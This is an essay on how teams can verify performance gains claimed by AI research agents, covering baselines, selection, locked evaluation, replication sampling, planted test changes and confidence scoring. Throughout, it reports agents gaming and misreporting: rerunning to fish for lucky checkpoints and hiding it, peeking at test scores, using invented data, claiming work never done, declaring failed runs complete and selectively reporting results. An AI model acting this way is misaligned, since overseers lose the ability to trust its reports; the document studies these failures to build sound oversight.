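*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes agents in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started from a strong existing program, but most of their gains came from shortening its training schedule, which was longer than necessary. The original took 10.5 passes through the data, and every run of both models cut this to between 9.0 and 9.75. Each solution was measured over 200 runs, so luck is unlikely to explain the gains.

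Suppose an agent adds a new component to such a program, shortens the schedule and reduces the training time by 15%. If the old program also works with 9.5 passes, shortening its schedule alone saves about 9.5%. Compared with this tuned program, the new component saves only about 6%. The 15% saving would repeat on any number of seeds, but only the 6% counts toward justifying the extra code.

A strong starting point reduces this error. In Parameter Golf, most techniques showed smaller gains among competitive entries than across all entries. Prime Intellect started its agents from the leaderboard's tuned Muon entry, so the agents could not get credit for tuning that people had already done.

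An equally tuned baseline gets as many trials and as much compute as the candidate, over an equally wide range of settings. Even if the settings make no difference, trying 50 for the candidate and one for the baseline gives the candidate's best score an expected lead of about 2.2σ from noise alone. This advantage cancels out on average when both versions have the same number of trials and equal noise. After tuning, both versions need fresh confirmation runs at their chosen settings.

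### Reporting only the runs that went well

The previous section dealt with honest selection, in which the log shows how many candidates the agent tried. If the agent leaves its failures out of the log, nobody can correct for selection.

In InnovationEval, the two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to find a better training method. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol did not mention them.

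Owen and Bye excluded the gains from these reruns, which left Fable 5 with no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and with equal training time, the part that counted achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. The results come from one task, and Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of the behavior was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

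Luo and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on selection in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which both use a language model to choose which experiment to develop or report. They took five experiments from each of 20 projects, all ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best experiment by training and validation had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices.

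| System | Chose the best by validation, original scores | Chose the best by validation, reversed test scores | Chose the worst by validation, original scores | Chose the worst by validation, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Each percentage comes from 200 choices. Both systems clearly used the test scores to choose, so those scores can't serve as a final check. Withholding the test scores until the choice is final solves this.

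NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which covers a later talk by Shah, reports that the systems "fabricated results" and hid all but the best of several runs. The paper supports a narrower claim, that the systems sometimes used undisclosed invented data and favored experiments with high test scores. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were worth taking seriously and added that such systems already carry warnings that they need human oversight.

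Selection can also start before the first run, when the agent chooses its benchmarks. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each of 20 benchmarks, it chose from the easiest group 47% of the time, up from 18%. Even a complete report on the chosen benchmarks could then be too favorable, so the choice of tests belongs in the written plan.

The log makes these faults much easier to find. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for four kinds of fault in research projects, half of which contained the fault. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. With the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones, so a flag has a Bayes factor of only 2.6. If one project in ten is faulty, about 22% of flagged projects will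 have the fault. An automated audit of this quality can be used to choose what a person reads first, but it shouldn't be used to accept or reject a gain.

### Conditions to meet before testing a gain

Before anyone calculates a p-value, four conditions should hold:

1. The agent can't change the evaluation code, the test data or the scoring seeds.
2. The log contains every run, including those that failed or stopped early.
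3. The baseline has had as much tuning as the candidate.
4. The gain is below an upper limit set in advance, or someone has inspected it and found no fault.

If one of the first three fails, the team should fix the problem and measure again, because a stricter α won't help.

Prime Intellect's test on the NanoGPT speedrun shows one way to meet the first two conditions. The agent works in a closed environment where it sees only its own directory, the Python software and a read-only copy of the data. To claim a record, it must run a fixed command that does eight training runs. The command writes the exact source code and all eight losses to a file, and a separate program that the agent can't edit checks the average. Prime Intellect introduced such restrictions partly because agents in earlier experiments had stopped runs too early.

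Locking the evaluation code doesn't make it correct. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an agent that searches for mathematical objects, includes a test of the checker. Before the search, the system runs the checker on at least four cases with known outcomes, including invalid ones that it must reject. A fresh agent then tries to construct invalid solutions that the checker accepts, and the system tests each one on it. Another agent gets only the problem statement and the best solution. If that agent writes its own check, it is less likely to repeat an error in the original checker.

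For a training loop, the known cases could be the unedited baseline, a copy with an edit that does nothing, and a deliberately damaged model. The evaluation should reproduce the baseline's known score, show no real difference between the baseline and the copy, and give the damaged model a clearly worse score. If the metric is bits per byte, the evaluation should also check that the probabilities add up to 1 and that no prediction uses the token it is predicting or any later one.

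The program that starts the runs should write the log, since an agent that writes its own can leave things out. The team can then check the log against computing time. One processor can complete at most 96 five-minute runs in eight hours. If the log lists 70 and the processor was busy the whole time, about two hours are unaccounted for. The missing time may have gone to harmless compilation or crashes, but the team should find out before trusting the best score.

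### Setting the upper limit

An upper limit identifies gains that are too large to accept without inspection. Some very large gains are real, so exceeding the limit is not a reason to reject a change. In three days, the record in the LoRA speedrun described earlier fell from almost 12 minutes to under two. The limit can be fairly low, because an inspection may take only an hour or two, while accepting a faulty measurement can misdirect the rest of the search.

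One method is to inspect any gain larger than every confirmed gain so far. If the new gain comes from the same distribution as *k* earlier ones, the chance that it is the largest is 1/(*k* + 1), by the same reasoning as for records from noise. With 20 earlier gains, a real improvement would trigger inspection about 5% of the time. The rule doesn't assume that gains follow a bell curve, and it leads to more inspections when there are few earlier gains. Gains usually shrink as a search progresses, so it is better to compare against recent ones and express them all as percentages. The earlier gains used for comparison must all have been inspected, because one large invalid gain would raise the threshold for all later ones.

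If only the average past gain is available, the limit requires an assumption about how gains vary. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* reports that 77 records reduced the time in the main NanoGPT speedrun from 45 minutes to 1.4. The average reduction per record is:

1 − (1.4/45)^(1/77) ≈ 4.4%

If the gains follow an exponential distribution on a logarithmic scale, only one real record in 100 would cut the time by more than about 19%. A fat-tailed distribution would produce more of these large gains, and so more unnecessary inspections, but no real gain would be lost.

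In Parameter Golf, single techniques rarely improved the score by more than 1%, and the best verified score at the end was 1.058. A limit of 2% on improvements over that score would have triggered inspection of any new claim below about 1.037. That includes Idan3011's 0.3922, which implied an improvement over the baseline five times as large as the whole contest achieved, and the 0.6633 that *Return to the Competition* reports for a method that fits 1,536 numbers to each stretch of 96 tokens during evaluation. The research models the author consulted had all predicted diminishing returns after 24 to 32 steps of fitting, but the score kept improving through 64. A gain that contradicts predictions is a good reason for someone else to inspect the method.

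Known bounds, when they exist, are a better check on a gain than past gains are. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices by the standard method takes 1.1 × 10¹² operations, so a processor that can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second needs at least 1.1 milliseconds. A measured time of 0.8 milliseconds would mean that the program did less work or that the timer was wrong.

Some bounds are less exact. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, reviewers examined 138 of the 500 problems (27.6%) and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A solver that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%. A higher score is possible because a correct solution can still pass a flawed test by chance, but it would justify checking whether the model had seen the published solutions.

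A limit based on a known bound also needs an allowance for noise. In Luo and colleagues' test with 20% of labels reversed, the bound is 80%. With 10,000 test examples, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/10,000), or 0.4 points, so setting the limit three standard errors above the bound gives 81.2%. With 30% reversed, the limit is 71.4%. The next table applies these limits to the seven runs in which the researchers found partial or invented data.

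| System | Bound | Reported test accuracy | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 66.0% | No |
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 71.0% | No |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 80.3% | No |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 70% | 97.5% | Yes |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 70% | 100% | Yes |

The limits catch four of the seven faulty runs and flag none of the other 33. They miss a run on invented data because it scored only 66%. Faulty measurements don't always produce high scores, so the other three conditions apply to small gains too.

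Small faults can also pass one at a time. If each adds 1% and the limit is 2%, none triggers inspection, but after 20 accepted changes the program could appear about 20% better than it is. A second limit on the total gain since the last inspection would catch this. When a gain exceeds either limit, the agent should stop building on the new program until someone has read the change, checked which data the evaluation used and scored the program with independently written code.

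## Setting the amount of checking from the agent's record

Confirming a change, inspecting it and scoring it with independent code can take longer than finding it. A team can check fewer new claims from an agent whose earlier claims have held up, but it has to measure how often they did. An agent's own assurance that its work is complete is weak evidence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models working in the coding program Claude Code. Of their 849 failed runs, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. Even if every successful run ended with the same message, the message would be only about 1.3 times as likely after a success as after a failure (a Bayes factor of 1/0.755).

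### Estimating the replication rate

The replication rate is the share of accepted claims that hold up when someone else tests them again. A team can estimate it in four steps:

1. Close the list of accepted claims, so that nobody can add or remove any.
2. Decide how many to test, and draw that number at random.
3. Ask a person or a separate agent to repeat each comparison with fresh seeds and, if possible, new data and newly written evaluation code.
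4. Count the successes and calculate a lower bound on the rate.

If all *n* claims replicate, the 95% lower bound is the rate at which *n* straight successes would have only a 5% chance:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Twenty successes in 20 tests give a lower bound of 86%, and reaching a bound of 95% requires 59 successes in 59. Failures lower the bound quickly, to 78% for 19 successes in 20 and 72% for 18. The table shows how many claims a team has to test to reach a given bound.

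| Lower bound wanted | Claims needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

These bounds hold only if the team fixes the number of claims in advance. A team that keeps drawing claims until it gets 20 straight successes will eventually approve almost any agent.

If the list is short, the bound for the whole list is somewhat better. If 20 of 40 accepted claims are tested and all 20 replicate, at least 36 of the 40 are sound, at 95% confidence. The four possible failures would all be among the 20 untested claims.

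A replication can also fail because it uses too few runs. If each replication has 80% power, an agent whose claims are all true will pass 20 out of 20 only about 1% of the time. With 99% power, it will do so 82% of the time, but each replication will need about twice as many runs at α = 0.01. The number of runs should be based on the minimum worthwhile gain rather than the gain in the log, which is probably too large.

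The agent must not choose which claims to test. Suppose that 30 of its 100 accepted claims are false. If it picks the 20 with the largest gains, all 20 may replicate, which would put the lower bound on the replication rate at 86% when the true rate is 70%. If the 20 claims were drawn at random, all of them would replicate in fewer than one in a thousand draws.

An agent can select results in a biased way without intending to mislead. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code and Codex compete on the NanoGPT speedrun, it used a Claude agent to monitor their progress. The monitor reported Claude's best result as 2,950 steps and Codex's as 3,027, although Codex had a statistically valid run at 2,949. The monitor left that run out because Codex had not committed it to the shared code record. Nobody had told the monitor to ignore uncommitted runs, and elsewhere in the same answer it included some by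 Claude.

In another case, Claude reported that Codex had never repeated a result with several seeds. Codex had, but its file names ended in "_seed2" where Claude expected "_s2". Prime Intellect calls these observations "mostly vibe, plus some concrete examples". A few cases aren't enough to tell favoritism from careless searching, but either would make a sample unrepresentative.

### When the record starts afresh

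A replication rate is specific to the model, task, evaluation, and acceptance rules it was measured with, so the old record no longer applies if any of these changes.

Models can differ greatly on the same task. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems, most of them from scientists at US national laboratories. For each problem, an agent had to run experiments and write a paper. An automated judge compared the paper with the code and logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed this integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

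Astra passed 11 of 15, which puts the lower bound on its pass rate at about 49%. For an agent that passed none of 15, the upper bound is 18%. The difference between Astra and Sol could still be due to chance. Astra was also the judge, so part of its lead may come from grading its own work.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) breaks down 540 judgments of what appear to be the same submissions. The submitted paper disagreed with its code in 0% of the relevant checks for Astra, 16% for Sol, 28% for Opus 5.5, and 56 to 84% for the other six. A team that replaced Astra with one of those six and kept the same audit schedule would check far too little.

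A record can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. As easy improvements run out, a smaller share of the agent's proposals work, so a smaller share of its accepted changes are real. Recent claims are therefore the best guide.

Relaxing the acceptance threshold also starts a new record, because the agent earned the old one under the stricter rule. The team should list in advance every event that starts a new record. Otherwise it could erase a bad record by calling any small edit to the instructions a new setup.

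### Planting changes with known effects

A sample of accepted claims can't show how many real gains the team rejected. To measure both false acceptances and false rejections, the team can plant changes whose effects it already knows and send them through the whole pipeline, from the first screening run to the person who approves the change.

A useless planted edit should still change the course of training. If it only renames a variable, a run with the same seed will usually give the same score, so the edit can't pass by luck. The edit can instead draw one extra random number at the start and discard it, which has no useful effect but changes the random draws that follow.

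A planted improvement, such as a confirmed one removed from the incumbent and resubmitted, should have an effect close to the minimum worthwhile gain, because a much larger effect is too easy to detect. In PACE's first experiment, the planted gain was so large that even a simple paired test detected it.

If the pipeline accepts none of 59 useless edits, its false acceptance rate is at most 5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 useless edits, all rejected. If the pipeline accepts 16 of 20 useful changes of a given size, its power to detect gains of that size is at least 60%, at the same confidence. Most useless edits fail after one short run, so testing 59 of them takes about five hours in autoresearch. The team has to disguise both kinds of planted change as ordinary proposals and remove any that pass.

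The same method can test reviewers. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a benchmark that corrupts some of the claims in a research record and counts how many an audit agent finds. In a separate experiment, eight machine learning researchers looked for 36 errors planted in an agent-written paper. All had the paper and its code, and four also had an audit agent. With only four people in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences between them.

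The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a log of accept and reject decisions can't show whether the reviewer distinguished signal from noise. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so to measure false alarms, the team also has to include sound claims that look just as surprising as the errors.

### Scoring the agent's confidence

A team can also ask the agent for the probability that each accepted gain will replicate, and record the answer before the replication starts. A reliability table groups the claims by their stated probability and gives the share of each group that replicated. The Brier score summarizes the errors in one number:

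Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25. An agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

In an invented example, an agent makes ten claims and five replicate.

| Stated probability | Claims | Replicated | Observed rate | Sum of squared errors |
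|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.85 |
| 70% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 1.07 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 50% | 2.42 |

The Brier score is 2.42/10, or 0.242, hardly better than always answering 50%. But the groups with higher stated probabilities had higher replication rates. If we replace each stated probability with its group's observed rate, the score falls to 0.147. That figure is too favorable, because we are testing the correction on the same ten claims we used to make it. With so few claims, the observed rates are also very imprecise. Four successes in five are compatible with any true rate from 28 to 99%.

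*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives the formula for another common measure, the expected calibration error. This is the average difference between the stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of claims in each group. In the example it is 0.26. A comparison in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates how this measure can be misleading by itself. One agent gives every submission a 70% chance of being correct, while another gives correct submissions 95% and incorrect ones 30%. If 70% of submissions are correct, the calibration error is 0 for the first agent and 0.125 for the second. Yet only the second agent's estimates help to find the errors, and its Brier score is much better (0.03 compared with 0.21).

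Real agents tend to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. An agent that answered 77% for every task at that success rate would have a Brier score of 0.47, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three methods it tested, and concluded that the scores are useful for ranking but must be recalibrated before they can be treated as probabilities.

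A team can therefore use stated confidence to decide which claims to check most, provided that it still samples the confident ones and weights each group's results by its share of all claims. Suppose that 60 of 100 claims have high stated confidence and 40 have low, and the team tests ten of each. If all ten confident claims replicate but only five of the others do, the estimated replication rate is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%, or 80%. Without the weighting, 15 successes in 20 tests would give 75%.

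### How well agents' conclusions hold up

Published studies of agents' conclusions seem to disagree sharply. The most negative results come from two "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In each, an agent received the research question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. The unpublished paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent's two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

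The agents seem to have reported their numbers honestly. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents gave up attractive claims when later tests contradicted them. But the agents' conclusions went too far. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". An agent can make the same mistake in an acceptance log by writing "this method does not help" after one short run.

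In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the experts' criticisms and never recommended acceptance. But it gave serious and minor problems similar weight, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether this reviewer recognizes good work. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar failures. The evidence is still limited to two papers, and the expert reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The researchers also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the work.

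A much larger study reached a more favorable result. Between August and November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories each produced a study on the research platform alphaXiv. Times Higher Education reports that the agents' papers scored higher than recent human preprints on rigor and claim calibration, or how well the claims fit the evidence, but lower on novelty and significance. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that two AI judges compared 202 agent papers with similar human ones without being told which were which. It gives average claim calibration scores of 9.32 out of 10 for the agents and 7.23 for the humans.

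The same study found that the agents often overstated negative results and overlooked errors in the code when they evaluated work from the text alone. According to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), rerunning code to check important criticisms reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%). It is unclear from the article whether the reversed conclusions were those of the papers or of their critics. All 156 cases had already drawn serious criticism, so 49% is not the error rate for all 936 studies.

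Kosmos, an agent that analyzes data and reads scientific literature, falls in between. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the agent's reports without seeing its code or sources. The scientists supported 79.4% of them. The counts below are consistent with the percentages for each type of statement.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% lower bound |
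|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 75% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 66% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 37% |

If the statements are independent, synthesis would score this far below the other types by chance only about once in 60 times. A team should therefore keep separate records for measurements ("this change lowers the loss by 0.002") and explanations ("it works because the gradients are smaller"). Replicating the measurement doesn't test the explanation. The Kosmos figures come from its developers, who chose three "representative" reports, so the figures aren't a replication rate from a random sample.

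Most of the apparent conflict disappears when we compare what each study measured.

| Study | Unit judged | Basis of the judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | Whole paper | Experts' knowledge of the question | 2/6 and 1/6 |
| 936 agent studies | Whole paper | AI judges comparing claims with the reported evidence | 9.32, compared with 7.23 for humans |
| *Into the Unknown* | Whole submission | Paper, code and logs, with every check required to pass | 21 of 135 passed |
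| Kosmos | Single statement | Scientists' own analysis or reading | 79.4% supported |

A paper can earn high ratings for claim calibration and still report faulty results, because its claims can fit its tables perfectly even if a bug in the code produced those tables. It matters just as much whether accuracy is measured per statement or per report. A Kosmos report contributed 34 statements on average. If each statement is independently correct 79.4% of the time, a report that long has about one chance in 2,500 of containing no errors. Even at 99% accuracy per statement, 29% of such reports would contain at least one error. A strict check on whole submissions will therefore fail many agents whose individual statements are mostly right.

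The Kosmos test is the closest model for accepting gains, because someone else repeated the analysis one claim at a time. A rating based on the text of a report is weak evidence of whether the gain will replicate.

### A sample acceptance policy

Fernhill, an invented team, uses an agent to improve a small language model. Each training run takes five minutes. The noise floor σ is 0.0007 bits per byte, the minimum worthwhile gain is 0.0015, and about 3% of the agent's proposals work. The team keeps this policy in a file that the agent can't edit.

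| Stage | Normal rule | Event that tightens it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Run each new incumbent ten times with fresh seeds and use only those runs as its record. | If σ doubles, use four times as many runs at every later stage. |
| Screening | One run must beat the incumbent's average by 0.001. | If more than 9 of 60 planted useless edits pass, require the average of two runs. |
| Confirmation | Eight fresh runs must average at least 0.0015 better than the incumbent, with p < 0.001 against no gain. | If a planted useless edit passes, use 16 runs and retest everything accepted since the last clean planted test. |
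| Validity | A person inspects any gain above 0.01, and the whole program once uninspected gains total 0.02. | If the inspection finds a faulty measurement, inspect the next 20 accepted changes, whatever their size. |
| Planted changes | Submit five useless and two useful changes a week. | If the pipeline rejects 8 or more of 24 useful ones, double the confirmation runs. |
| Stated confidence | Always replicate claims with a stated probability below 60%, in addition to the random sample. | If the Brier score over 20 claims is worse than that of always stating the past replication rate, ignore stated confidence. |
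| Replication | Replicate the first 20 accepted claims, then a random one in four if all 20 succeed, and one in ten after 59 in 59. If one or two of the first 20 fail, replicate 20 more before relaxing. | After three failures in a block of 20, or a new model, task or evaluation, replicate every claim again. |
| Adoption | At the end of a search, score the winner once on new text and on a model twice as deep. | If either gain is less than half the gain in the search, keep the old program and collect a new holdout. |

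Screening lets through about 9% of useless changes and 91% of true gains of 0.002. Confirmation then accepts about 93% of the gains that pass screening, so roughly 85% of true gains of this size pass both stages. In a typical night the agent screens 40 changes, confirms four or five and accepts one. This takes about 86 runs, including ten to measure the new incumbent, or a little over seven hours.

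Each replication uses 12 runs of each version, which gives over 99% power to detect a true gain of 0.0015. A replication takes two hours, so the first 20 take 40 hours of computing. An agent with a true replication rate of 80% has about a 1% chance of passing all 20, and one with a rate of 90% has a 12% chance.

If Fernhill replicates one in four accepted claims, reaching 59 replications would take another 156 accepted claims, or about five months. Fernhill will probably have changed models by then, so it will rarely reach the one-in-ten level.

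The limit of three failures allows for bad luck. An agent with a true rate of 95% will reach it in about 8% of blocks, while an agent with a rate of 70% will reach it in about 96%. But relaxed checking is slow to detect a decline. If the rate fell to 70% after Fernhill began testing one claim in four, the third failure would come after ten replications on average. By then the agent would have added about 40 changes to the program, about 12 of them false.
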